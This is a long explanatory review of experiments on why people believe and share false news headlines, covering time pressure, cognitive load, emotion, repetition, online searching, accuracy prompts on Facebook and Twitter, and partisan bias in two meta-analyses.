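In Sultan and colleagues' experiment, people judged 72.7% of headlines correctly without a deadline and 69.6% with one, a difference of about one more mistake in every 32 headlines. Participants had a reason to try, since they earned five pence for each correct answer and lost that bonus on any headline where they ran out of time.

Accuracy fell about equally for true and false headlines, so the deadline reduced discernment without making people generally more or less trusting. Bago and colleagues had found that a second look changed belief only in false headlines. The results could differ because of the dot-memory task, the payment or the choice of headlines. Sultan and colleagues had removed headlines that nearly everyone got right or nearly everyone got wrong.

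High scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) kept their advantage in discernment when they had only six seconds to judge a headline. Bago and colleagues also found that high scorers had an advantage when they answered in a hurry, though it grew when people had more time. This suggests that high scorers do better partly because of what they know or because their first impressions are better, not only because they think longer about each headline.

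Two experiments published in 2026 tested the effects of time pressure and mental load separately. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, sent news items to the phones of 110 students at the University of Konstanz three times a day for two weeks. They took the items from the German news service *Tagesschau* or from BBC News shortly after publication. An OpenAI GPT-4 model wrote a faithful paraphrase and a false version of each item, and students saw either the original or one of these two versions, chosen at random. In *Samply Stream API*, which describes the software, the team calls the study a conceptual replication of Bago and colleagues' experiment.

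The text sometimes disappeared after seven seconds, but students always had unlimited time to answer. When their reading time was limited, they rated false items as 0.22 points more accurate on a five-point scale, while their ratings of true items did not change significantly. True and false versions came from the same stories, so students could not do well by recognising the style of a dubious website.

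The result supports Bago and colleagues' finding but complicates their explanation. These students had unlimited time to think but could not see the text while answering. People in the other condition could reread it and check a detail that seemed odd, so careful reading may matter as much as deliberation. The sample was narrow (96 of the 110 were women), and students learned after each item whether it was false, which may have made them warier than ordinary readers.

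In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) asked 634 people at five Chilean universities to judge COVID-19 headlines, with no deadline, while remembering a five-digit number. People forgot more digits when they had to judge a headline before recalling them, but they judged the headlines about as well with this memory load as without it. They accepted 9.2% of false headlines with the load and 8.4% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

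This does not show that distraction is harmless. Participants' average d′ was about 2.8, far above the 1.37 of the hypothetical reader in the first section, so most of the headlines were probably too easy for the load to matter. They also spent 0.7 seconds longer on each headline under load, which may have made up for the distraction. A deadline prevents people from taking extra time to compensate.

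### Telling people to use emotion or reason

In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) first looked at correlations by asking 409 people how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions and then showing them headlines. People who reported stronger emotions tended to believe more false headlines but not more true ones. This held for both positive feelings, such as excitement, and negative ones, such as fear. Four states closer to concentration (interested, alert, determined and attentive) had no significant relationship with discernment between true and false headlines.

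In a second set of data, from 1,089 people given no special instructions, those who said they had relied more on emotion believed more false headlines. Those who said they had relied more on reason were more likely to believe true headlines, but no less likely to believe false ones. These correlations don't show that emotion causes mistakes, because people in an emotional state might also be tired or careless, and someone who has just believed an outrageous story might report using emotion because the story made them angry.

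To test whether relying on emotion or reason changes how people judge headlines, Martel and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,884 people in total. They told some participants that emotion leads to good decisions and asked them to judge the headlines "by relying on emotion, rather than reason". They told others that reason leads to good decisions and asked them to rely on reason rather than emotion. In three of the experiments, a control group got neither instruction.

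On a six-point accuracy scale, false headlines averaged 1.20 points above the minimum in the control group and 1.32 in the emotion group, an increase of 10%. Ratings of true headlines did not differ significantly. Compared with no instruction, telling people to use reason did not detectably reduce belief in false headlines or improve discernment. People told to use reason also did not favour congenial headlines more than people told to use emotion, contrary to what Kahan's account would predict.

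Martel and colleagues suggest that people in the control group were already trying to reason. On a five-point scale, they rated their use of reason at 3.90 on average, compared with 4.14 in the group told to use it and 2.91 in the emotion group. The instructions therefore lowered people's reported use of reason more than they raised it. A website might gain little by simply asking its raters to "be rational".

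The causal result is also fragile. It appeared in the three Mechanical Turk experiments but not in the fourth, whose 1,175 participants came from Lucid and followed the instructions less closely. Martel and colleagues concede that their wording was heavy-handed and that participants may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Someone told to rely on emotion could reasonably rate how satisfying a headline felt without believing it any more.

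### Why repeated headlines feel truer

Feelings can also mislead people who haven't been told to rely on them. Someone who scrolls past the Clinton story on Monday may be more likely to believe it when they see it again on Thursday. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, which Hasher and colleagues first reported in 1977 using general-knowledge statements. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a claim easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign that the claim is true.

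Calvillo and Smelter's summary of the research suggests that the effect of repetition on belief is hard to avoid. It can last for weeks or months, it occurs even with implausible statements, and people with a more analytic thinking style are no less prone to it. Even people who know that a statement is false can find it more believable when they see it again.

Repetition makes both true and false headlines seem truer, so it does not help people tell them apart. In signal detection terms, it lowers the threshold for saying "true". Sultan and colleagues found that familiarity affected this threshold much more than party loyalty did. But they measured familiarity by asking participants which headlines they recognised, and people might say they recognise a headline because they believe it. Experiments that control who sees a headline twice avoid this problem.

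Calvillo and Smelter tested whether people could resist the effect by thinking about truth the first time they saw a headline. Participants rated either how interesting or how truthful 16 headlines were, then rated the accuracy of those 16 and 16 new ones. The first experiment, with 172 people, was too small to produce a clear result, so the researchers ran a second with 403 people and only political headlines.

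People who had first rated headlines for interest gave repeated false headlines an average accuracy rating of 2.28 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.07 for new ones. Among those who had first rated headlines for truthfulness, the averages were 2.18 and 2.17, so the initial truth rating almost eliminated the effect of repetition on false headlines. For true and false headlines together, rating truthfulness first reduced the effect from 0.38 to 0.13 standard deviations.

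The benefit was smaller than this comparison suggests. Only half of the change came from lower ratings of repeated false headlines (2.18 instead of 2.28). The other half came from higher ratings of new ones (2.17 instead of 2.07), which the first task should not have raised. Some participants may also have remembered calling a headline false and wanted to be consistent. Calvillo and Smelter used different scales for the two ratings to make copying harder, but participants could still have remembered their verdict without the exact number.

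An initial truth rating also helps only if readers have some knowledge to check the claim against. Calvillo and Smelter adapted their method from experiments by Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, who used general statements instead of headlines. In those experiments, rating truth first removed the effect of repetition only when people already knew enough to recognise the false statements.

### When people look things up

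Deliberation is limited by what a reader already knows. Someone who has never heard of a local official cannot work out by reflection whether that official resigned yesterday. Many media-literacy guides recommend looking such claims up, but Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that searching online often makes misinformation seem more believable.

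Five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021 used popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites. In most of the experiments, participants saw the articles within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict determined whether an article was classed as true or as false/misleading. Some participants searched online before judging an article, and others judged it without being told to search. In three experiments, the same people judged the article before and after searching.

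The table shows how searching changed the percentage of people who called an article true. Numbers in italics were not statistically significant.

| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Before and after searching | +7.1 | *+2.1* |
| 3 | Before and after, months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Before and after, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | *+3.0* |
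| 5 | Separate groups, with browser tracking | +10.7 | +15 |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of participants who had correctly rejected a false article changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed a false article changed their answer to "false or misleading".

In the first and fifth experiments, searching raised belief in true articles at least as much as belief in false ones, so it made people more likely to believe what they had read but did not clearly damage discernment. In the before-and-after experiments, the increase was larger for false articles. Among true articles, belief rose most for those from low-quality sites and only a little for those from mainstream outlets, perhaps because most people already believed the mainstream ones.

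Browser tracking in the fifth experiment suggests why searching can mislead. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in the results, compared with 15% when the article was true. Low-quality sites copy one another, so a false story can seem to have several independent sources. When a search on a topic returns little except low-quality material, researchers call the topic a data void.

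How often people saw unreliable sites depended on their search terms. Across all the false articles, searches that repeated the headline or web address returned an unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One misleading article warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States. None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those that included "engineered" did. People who saw more unreliable results were also more likely to believe the false article, but the researchers did not assign the results at random, so they cannot show that the results caused the belief.

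The fact-checkers often disagreed about these articles, with an agreement score of 0.42 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). When Aslett and colleagues analyzed only the false articles whose verdict did not depend on a single fact-checker, searching still tended to raise belief in them, but the effect was no longer significant in some experiments.

Searching does not always mislead people. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, and their average credibility rating for the videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had doubted the videos from the start. A search may also help more when reliable pages are easy to find. The famine example suggests that volunteers who check claims may do better to search for the event in their own words than to paste in the headline.

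## Accuracy prompts: do people share false news because they are not thinking about truth?

An accuracy prompt is a short reminder to think about truth, such as a request to rate one unrelated headline before deciding what to share. If people share false news because they are not paying attention to truth, a prompt should make them share less of it. In surveys, prompts reduce people's willingness to share false headlines by about 10%. In the largest trials on Facebook and Twitter (now X), they reduced the sharing of dubious content by roughly 3% to 6% among people who had recently shared some. Inattention therefore seems to cause some of the sharing. Pennycook and colleagues argued in 2021 that it causes about half, but that estimate depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

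### Sharing headlines without believing them

In August 2019, Pennycook and colleagues showed 36 political headlines, half true and half false, to about 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk. One group said whether each headline was accurate, and the other said whether they would consider sharing it. The table shows how many percentage points more often people answered yes when a headline was true or when it suited their politics.

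| Question | True rather than false | Congenial rather than uncongenial |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | +55.9 | +10.1 |
| Would you consider sharing it? | +5.9 | +19.3 |

When people judged a headline's accuracy, whether it was true mattered much more than whether it matched their politics, but politics mattered more when they chose what to share. One false headline read "Over 500 'Migrant Caravaners' Arrested With Suicide Vests". Only 15.7% of Republicans called it accurate, but 51.1% of those asked about sharing said they would consider sharing it.

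Participants rated 18.2% of the false headlines that suited their politics as accurate, but would have considered sharing 37.4%. Even if everyone who believed such a headline would have considered sharing it, mistaken belief would explain only about half of the willingness to share.

The other half could come from inattention, or from people who knew the headlines were false and didn't mind. When Pennycook and colleagues asked how important it was to share only accurate news, the most common answer was "extremely important". In a separate survey of 401 people, respondents said accuracy mattered more to them than whether an item was surprising, interesting, funny or in line with their politics. These answers are weak evidence, because people can easily say they value accuracy even if they don't.

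### What one question changes

Accuracy prompts provide a better test. In three experiments, Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants to rate the accuracy of a single non-political headline, supposedly to pretest it for another study. All participants then said how likely they would be to share 20 or 24 political headlines on Facebook.

The first two experiments had 727 and 780 participants from Mechanical Turk. The prompt lowered willingness to share false headlines by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and made no significant difference for true ones. The gap in willingness to share true and false headlines was 2.0 times as large with the prompt in one experiment and 2.4 times as large in the other. These ratios make the changes look larger than they were, because the gap without the prompt was only about 0.05.

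The third experiment used a more representative sample from Lucid, with 671 people in the main analysis. Some of them rated how funny a headline was instead of how accurate it was. This made no difference to what they would share, so looking at a headline and rating it was not enough to improve their choices. Asking people whether it is important to share only accurate news did improve them, though slightly less than rating accuracy did.

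The prompt seems to have changed what people thought about rather than what they valued. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the prompt did not later rate accuracy as more important than other participants did. The prompt also reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people had found least believable. However, someone who guessed that the researchers wanted careful answers would also avoid sharing those headlines. The cover story about a pretest made such guesses less likely but could not prevent them.

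Pennycook and colleagues also fitted their formula for sharing, which has separate terms for attention and preference, to two of these experiments. They estimated that people without a prompt took accuracy into account in about 40% of sharing decisions in one experiment and 60% in the other. People did not value political appeal significantly more than accuracy in either experiment. The reliability of these estimates depends on how well the formula describes the way people choose.

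### Dividing the blame

To estimate how much each cause contributes, Pennycook and colleagues used data from August 2017, with 398 people in the main analysis. A control group only said which headlines they would share. The other group rated each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it, which made them unlikely to forget about accuracy.

Let C be the fraction of false headlines that the control group would share, and T the fraction that the other group would share. Let a be the fraction of the false headlines counted in T that people had just rated as accurate. The three shares are then:

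Inattention = (C − T) / C

Mistaken belief = a × T / C

Knowing sharing = (1 − a) × T / C

If the control group shared 100 false headlines, the published results imply that an equally large group that rated each headline's accuracy first would share about 49. Pennycook and colleagues attribute the difference of 51 to inattention. Of the 49, people would have rated about 33 as accurate, which counts as mistaken belief, and about 16 as inaccurate, which counts as knowing sharing.

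The 95% intervals are wide, at 38% to 62% for inattention, 25% to 42% for mistaken belief and 11% to 22% for knowing sharing. Knowing sharing was clearly the smallest of the three, but the difference between inattention and mistaken belief could be due to chance (p = .098). Pennycook and colleagues devised this calculation after running the experiment. They had planned only to test whether rating headlines for accuracy improved people's sharing choices. The two rounds of data gave very similar estimates, which makes a chance result less likely.

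The subtraction isolates inattention only if rating a headline does nothing except draw attention to accuracy, and it probably does more. Someone who has just told researchers that a headline is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it, even if they would share it on Facebook. The calculation would attribute this person's sharing to inattention, although they would normally share the headline believing it to be false.

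Asking people to rate accuracy also makes them think harder. In Bago and colleagues' experiment, people accepted some false headlines in a hurry, then rejected them on a second look. If someone in the control group shared such a headline because they believed it at a glance, the subtraction would again count this as inattention. It may therefore fail to distinguish Ana, who believed the Clinton story too quickly, from Ben, who never considered whether it was true. Both problems make inattention look more important than it is.

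It is also hard to tell whether people who share a false headline believe it or know it is false. Someone who wants to share a headline may call it accurate to justify the choice, and experiments that pay people for correct answers show that accuracy ratings depend partly on motivation. Pennycook and colleagues also counted a rating of "somewhat accurate" as belief, though someone who gives it may still have doubts.

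Finally, the division applies to 24 particular headlines. Mistaken belief would probably account for more of the sharing if the false headlines were more believable. In *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online*, Epstein and colleagues (2021) found that people rated 40.9% of false COVID-19 headlines as accurate, while a separate group would have considered sharing 48.3%. That gap is much narrower than the one for political headlines that favored the reader's side, so mistaken belief could explain much more of the sharing.

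### The first test on Twitter

Survey answers may differ from what people do online, so Pennycook and colleagues also ran an experiment on 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars. Professional fact-checkers rate both of these right-leaning sites as highly untrustworthy. Twitter let an account send private messages only to its followers, so the researchers created accounts with names such as "CookingBot", followed people who had retweeted links to either site, and waited for some to follow back. About 8% did.

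The message thanked users for following and asked how accurate a non-political headline was. The researchers expected few replies, but they thought reading the question would be enough to make users think about accuracy. They randomly chose the day each user would get the message. They then compared the links users shared in the 24 hours after getting it with the links shared by users who had not yet received it.

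The researchers scored the links using fact-checkers' trust ratings of 60 news sites on a scale from 0 to 1. *The New York Times* scored 0.93, Fox News 0.39, Breitbart 0.16 and Infowars 0.02. Each link received its site's score, so a true story from Breitbart counted as low quality.

Before the message, the links users shared had an average quality score of 0.34. The message raised this average by 0.007, or 2.1%, counting days when users shared no rated links. On days when they would have shared at least one, the estimated increase was 4.8%, or about 0.016. By comparison, the scores of Breitbart and Fox News differ by 0.23. Many users may never have read the message, so it may have had a larger effect on those who did. The experiment did not measure how long the improvement lasted beyond the first day.

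Quality improved for retweets without a comment, which made up 72% of the data, but not for posts in which users wrote something themselves. The inattention account predicts this difference, because people who write a comment have probably thought more about the story.

The statistical evidence is messier than in the surveys. Pennycook and colleagues had preregistered several analyses, but later realized that none of them dealt properly with days on which users shared no links. So they ran 192 versions of the main analysis, and 82% of them showed a significant improvement. This suggests that the result does not depend on one convenient choice of analysis, but the versions are not independent confirmations because they all used the same data.

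### How large the effect is

The best current figures come from trials of advertisements on Facebook and Twitter, which Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2024) report in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*. Glauser still relied on their results in April 2026, in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*

Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, ran the Facebook trial on 33 million American users in early 2023. Over three weeks, users in the treatment group saw about three ads that encouraged them to think about accuracy. Among people who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the proportion who shared any in the hour after the first ad was 2.6% lower than in the control group. The ads did not significantly change how many other posts people shared. But over the full three weeks, the researchers detected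 no effect on the sharing of misinformation.

In three experiments on Twitter, Lin and colleagues targeted 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality sites, tweets about the "deep state" or hashtags from a Canadian anti-vaccination protest. They showed people about three ads a day for at least eight days. Users assigned to see the ads shared 3.7% less of this kind of content. Only about 60% of them saw an ad, and the estimated reduction for those who did was 6.3%. The effect did not noticeably fade during the campaign.

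A fourth experiment, on 81,290 people who had not shared such content recently, found no significant effect. Glauser's count of more than 157,000 Twitter users includes this experiment, but the 6.3% figure comes only from the other three.

The Twitter results also depend on what counts as dubious content. Two of the three successful experiments scored whole websites, and the Canadian one counted protest hashtags, which often express an opinion rather than a false claim. Lin and colleagues also found no significant change in the fraction of users' tweets that were low quality, so it is less certain that the ads changed the mix of what people shared.

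A small change in individual behaviour could have a larger effect on how far a story spreads, because when someone doesn't share it, their followers are less likely to see it. In computer simulations by Pennycook and colleagues, a 10% fall in the chance of sharing reduced the number of people who saw a false story by up to 40%. Nobody has yet measured an effect of that size on a real network.

Prompts have a larger effect in surveys, where participants can hardly miss them. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled all 20 experiments on prompts that their group completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Eleven of the 20 were unpublished, so the average does not come only from successful experiments. Willingness to share false headlines fell from 0.34 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, while willingness to share true ones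 did not change significantly. Rating a single headline for accuracy reduced the sharing of false headlines by about 8%. The reduction was 16.5% in experiments that repeated this prompt or combined it with others.

These reductions are far smaller than the 51% that Pennycook and colleagues found when people rated the accuracy of every headline before deciding whether to share it. The measures differ slightly, but the gap suggests that most of the inattention remains after one reminder, or that rating every headline reduces sharing of false news in other ways besides drawing attention to accuracy.

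The survey effect is not limited to the United States. Arechar and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, showed 34,286 people ten true and ten false headlines each about COVID-19. According to Lin and colleagues, the prompt reduced the sharing of false claims by 9.4%. (The same project also yielded accuracy ratings that researchers have used to study the judgment of crowds.)

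### A famous result and a weaker replication

Single experiments have given less consistent results than these averages. For *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) asked 856 Americans in March 2020 how willing they were to share 15 true and 15 false headlines about the new virus. Without a prompt, people were only 0.05 standard deviations more willing to share the true headlines than the false ones. Among those who had first rated the accuracy of an unrelated headline, the difference was 0.14. By the researchers' measure, the prompt made sharing discernment 2.8 times as high.

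Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) reported a preregistered replication of this experiment in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* They found no significant effect among their first 701 participants. After they added 882 more, the effect was significant but small. Sharing discernment was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt, as in the original, but 0.10 without it. The benefit was less than half as large as in the original because the unprompted group was more discerning than before.

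In the COVID-19 study, Republicans and Democrats were about equally good at judging the accuracy of headlines about COVID-19 early in the pandemic. Even so, in a companion survey of 853 people, participants were much better at telling true headlines from false ones when asked about accuracy than when asked about sharing. Pennycook and colleagues conclude that something more general than party loyalty distracts people from accuracy, such as the prospect of likes.

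Critics have also suggested that the effect of a prompt wears off within minutes. Pennycook and Rand could check this in eight of the experiments they pooled, using the order of the headlines. The improvement in discernment was 0.065 for the first four headlines and 0.045 for the later ones, and the overall decline was not quite significant (p = .062). The effect seems to last for the length of a survey, perhaps at reduced strength.

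Prompts worked better for people with high CRT scores, possibly because they are better at spotting falsehood once they look for it. A prompt cannot give readers knowledge or skill they lack. If high scorers shared better news only because they already had accuracy in mind, a reminder should have helped them least. In the 2021 toolkit study, Epstein and colleagues found that tips on spotting false news helped no more than rating one headline, which suggests that the tips also worked mainly as a reminder.

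Recent studies of younger people are consistent with this. *Trust issues* (2025) found that a prompt made older adolescents less likely to share inaccurate websites and more likely to share accurate ones, but did not help them decide which sources to trust. In *Good news or bad news* (2025), a prompt greatly reduced high school students' intention to share misinformation and slightly reduced their intention to share true items. The prompt also included a warning that positive stories were more likely to be false, so the result does not show the effect of a simple reminder.

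Other interventions can also work. *Combating misinformation* tested nine interventions, including accuracy prompts, on 33,233 Americans in the same setting and found that many kinds improved people's judgments or choices.

### Habit, unopened links and the sharing question

People might also share without thinking about truth out of habit. In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) argue that likes and comments train people to share whatever gets a reaction, until they do it automatically. In their research, the 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false news shared. These people also shared items that conflicted with their own politics, which party loyalty would not explain.

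The habit account overlaps with the inattention account, since habitual sharers are not thinking about accuracy either. But it implies that reminders will have less effect, because people with a strong habit will probably return to it after a reminder that might be enough for someone who was only distracted. The field trials give some support to both accounts. On Twitter, the private message improved the quick retweets that habit should affect most, but on Facebook a few ads had no detectable effect over three weeks. Neither trial measured how habitual each user's sharing was.

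In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) observe that most proposed remedies focus on users. They argue for changing the feedback that platforms give users, so that people can earn trust rather than likes.

Another possibility is that people share stories they have not read. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links and estimated that about 75% of shares came without a click. This is good evidence that people often share based on the headline, but they may still believe the headline is true.

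People's failure to open links also cannot explain the gap between accuracy judgments and sharing intentions in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment. Both groups saw only a headline, a picture and an opening sentence, yet those asked about accuracy could still tell most of the true stories from the false ones. Opening the link may matter more for a false story whose headline sounds plausible.

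Asking people whether they would share a headline may make them worse at judging whether it is true. Epstein and colleagues (2023) tested this with 3,157 Americans in *The social media context interferes with truth discernment*. People asked about both accuracy and sharing were worse at telling true headlines from false ones than people asked only about accuracy.

This result makes the three-way division harder to interpret. The division is calculated from the answers of people who were asked both questions about every headline, so the sharing question may have led some of them to rate false headlines as accurate. The 33% estimate for mistaken belief would then include errors caused by the experiment. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026) suggests that the accuracy question can also affect sharing. Chinese readers in that study were more willing to share false claims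 they had judged true, but judging the claims first may have made them pay more attention to accuracy than they normally would.

Anyone who collects accuracy ratings can avoid the interference by not asking raters what they would share. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that platforms could occasionally ask users to rate a random headline, which would remind them about accuracy and produce useful ratings.

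### Republicans and Democrats

Researchers agree that accuracy prompts help supporters of both American parties in surveys, but disagree about whether the effect is smaller for Republicans. In the first two survey experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, the prompt improved sharing discernment by 0.069 among Democrats and 0.035 among Republicans. In a later pooled analysis, Pennycook and Rand found a weaker effect for Republicans on Mechanical Turk, but no significant difference between the parties in the more representative samples from Lucid and YouGov.

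Researchers on both sides of this dispute then analysed the data together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) covers 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. The two teams ran 70 versions of the analysis, varying the definition of partisanship, the type of prompt and the rules for excluding participants. Prompts improved Republicans' or conservatives' choices about what to share in every version. The effect differed between the parties by a statistically significant amount in half of the versions, and prompts that asked people to rate a single headline worked better for Democrats than for Republicans. The teams still disagreed about whether the difference was real.

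Lin and colleagues measured actual sharing in their Twitter trials and found no significant party difference in the ads' effect, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. On the scale of their statistical model, the ads changed sharing by −0.038 overall, and the 95% interval for the party difference ran from −0.072 to 0.031. The effect could therefore have been similar for both parties or almost entirely confined to one.

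## Partisan bias in the pooled data

Two large meta-analyses have pooled dozens of headline experiments. People who think more analytically are better at telling true headlines from false ones, as the lack-of-reasoning account predicts. But people are also more likely to believe headlines that suit their politics, whether true or false, and the pooled data cannot show why. Paying people for correct answers usually shrinks this partisan gap by about 20% to 35%, but researchers disagree about what the payment changes and what the remaining gap consists of.

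### How a reader can be both lazy and biased

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, warn that discernment alone gives a limited picture of someone's judgment. They illustrate this with two sets of ratings, which could both come from the same reader:

| Headlines | True ones she calls true | False ones she calls true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
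| Uncongenial | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | +0.42 |

She is right 65% of the time about both congenial and uncongenial headlines. Her d′ of 0.84 is low, perhaps because she doesn't think much before answering. Her threshold for saying "true" is much lower for congenial headlines, which is partisan bias in Gawronski's sense.

More thought could make her better at telling true headlines from false ones without reducing her partisan bias. Suppose her d′ rises to 1.5 while her two thresholds, and therefore her partisan bias, stay the same. She would then accept 88% of true and 37% of false congenial headlines, and 63% of true and 12% of false uncongenial ones. She would be right 75% of the time.

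Suppose a website collected ratings only from people like her, all supporters of one party. Half of them would accept a false headline that favoured their party, and the same share would accept a true headline that favoured the other party, so the site could not use the ratings to tell the two apart. With equal numbers from each party, 65% would accept a true headline and 35% a false one, whichever party it favoured.

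### Better thinkers are more accurate and slightly more partisan

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Sultan and colleagues pooled 256,337 individual judgments made by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. They converted every answer to "true" or "false" and estimated discernment and response bias in a single statistical model. They used a separate model for familiarity because only six experiments had measured it. On average, participants judged 68% of headlines correctly.

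The table shows how much each factor changed discernment (d′) and people's readiness to say "true" (c with the sign reversed). Numbers in italics had 95% intervals that included zero.

| Factor | Discernment | Readiness to say "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Higher CRT score | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Congenial headline | *+0.10* | +0.29 |
| Higher CRT score and congenial headline (motivated reflection) | *+0.04* | +0.16 |
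| Familiar headline | *+0.16* | +1.03 |
| Republican rather than Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |
| Older | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | *+0.07* | +0.10 |

How well a headline fit a person's politics (its congeniality) affected how readily they called it true, but had no clear effect on how well they told true headlines from false ones. Sultan and colleagues found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans in the size of this bias. The estimates for congeniality, CRT scores, age and education compare cases one standard deviation above the average with cases one standard deviation below it.

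The estimate of 0.16 for motivated reflection means that congeniality had a larger effect on people with high CRT scores. It raised their readiness to say "true" by about 0.37, compared with 0.21 for low scorers. The next table converts these estimates into the approximate percentages of headlines that a person who is average in other respects would call true. It leaves out the two small effects of congeniality on discernment, which are in italics above.

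| CRT score | Congenial, true | Uncongenial, true | Congenial, false | Uncongenial, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73% | 65% | 40% | 32% |
| High | 79% | 67% | 24% | 14% |

High scorers have a slightly wider partisan gap (12 points rather than 8 for true headlines, and 10 rather than 8 for false ones). They also accept far fewer false headlines that suit their politics, because their better discernment outweighs their stronger bias. Pennycook and Rand's finding that reflective people were more doubtful about such headlines is therefore compatible with Kahan's claim that reflection goes with more partisan judgment. The pooled data still contradict the prediction that a reflective Trump supporter will believe the Clinton story more often than an unreflective one.

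Sultan and colleagues advise caution about motivated reflection because the effect is small and some studies with large, representative samples have not found it. Eight of the 31 experiments had no CRT scores, so the researchers filled in the average. About half had no information on which party each headline favoured, so the researchers had GPT-4 classify all the headlines. Its classifications matched existing ones 88% of the time. Errors like these would usually hide an effect rather than create one, but they make its size uncertain.

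Familiarity and congeniality are hard to separate. A conservative who follows conservative media will have seen more of the stories that favour conservatives. If those stories seem true because they are familiar, some or even all of the apparent political bias could be due to the illusory truth effect. The main model could not adjust for this.

Republicans' lower discernment is distinct from partisan bias. Sultan and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the news people see, since Republicans encounter more articles from unreliable sites and misinformation more often favours conservative positions.

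### Doubting news from the other side

Pfänder and Altay's broader meta-analysis covers 194,438 people in 40 countries, although 184 of its 303 results came from the United States. Most of the original papers reported only average ratings, so Pfänder and Altay could not calculate d′ and c for the whole set and used two simpler measures instead.

Pfänder and Altay measured discernment as the difference between the average accuracy ratings of true and false news. The difference was large, at 1.12 standard deviations. In the experiments for which they had individual answers, about 80% of participants rated true news as more accurate than false news, and about 12% did the reverse.

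They measured scepticism by subtracting the percentage of false headlines people wrongly accepted from the percentage of true ones they wrongly rejected. The imaginary reader wrongly rejects 50% of true uncongenial headlines and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones, so her scepticism score for uncongenial news is 50 − 20 = 30 points. Her score for congenial news is 20 − 50 = −30, so she is too credulous about it. Across all the experiments, people were slightly too sceptical, by 0.32 standard deviations.

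In the 14 papers that compared politically congenial and uncongenial news, scepticism was 0.78 standard deviations higher for uncongenial news, while discernment was about the same for both. Pfänder and Altay therefore agree with Sultan and colleagues that partisanship affects scepticism rather than discernment. Both results support Gawronski's objection that Pennycook and Rand had looked for bias in the wrong measure.

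Pfänder and Altay argue that people are too suspicious of their opponents' news rather than too trusting of their own. The scepticism score was 0.58 for uncongenial news and −0.20 for congenial news, though the score for congenial news was not quite significantly different from zero (interval −0.42 to 0.01). If they are right, it would help more to make people open to reliable news from the other side than to make them doubt their own side's stories.

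That conclusion depends on where zero lies, which is less certain than the gap of 0.78 between the two scores. If the false headlines were harder to spot, both scores would fall, and people would look gullible about their own side and roughly fair to the other, though the gap could stay the same.

### Why the two meta-analyses disagree

Sultan and colleagues found no overall tendency to favour "true" or "false" (−0.03, interval −0.11 to 0.05), whereas Pfänder and Altay found some scepticism. Part of the difference probably comes from how they scored answers. Suppose someone using a four-point scale rates every true headline "somewhat accurate" (3) and every false one "not at all accurate" (1). If a researcher converts these ratings to "true" and "false", the person has made no mistakes. Pfänder and Altay's analysis counts the same person as sceptical, because the ratings fall a third of the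 scale short on true headlines and have no error on false ones.

The results for different scales fit this explanation. The scepticism score was 0.51 in experiments with a four-point scale but only about 0.22 in those with a yes-or-no question. But hesitation cannot account for all of the scepticism, because Pfänder and Altay still found it when they calculated c from the individual answers they had.

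The choice of headlines also affects the results. Most researchers take false headlines from fact-checking sites, which tend to cover claims that someone has already found suspicious. Three papers, including the one by Aslett and colleagues on searching online, instead collected articles as outlets published them. People in those experiments had lower discernment than average and were too credulous rather than too sceptical. Headlines shown with a picture and an opening sentence, as on Facebook, also met with more scepticism than plain text. An average "baseline" bias therefore partly reflects the researchers' materials and should not be treated as a fact about human nature.

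The meta-analyses also have conflicting results on whether showing the outlet's name helps. Sultan and colleagues found that discernment was 0.44 higher when headlines appeared with a source, especially among Republicans. Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference, and their estimate was negative (−0.22, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.03).

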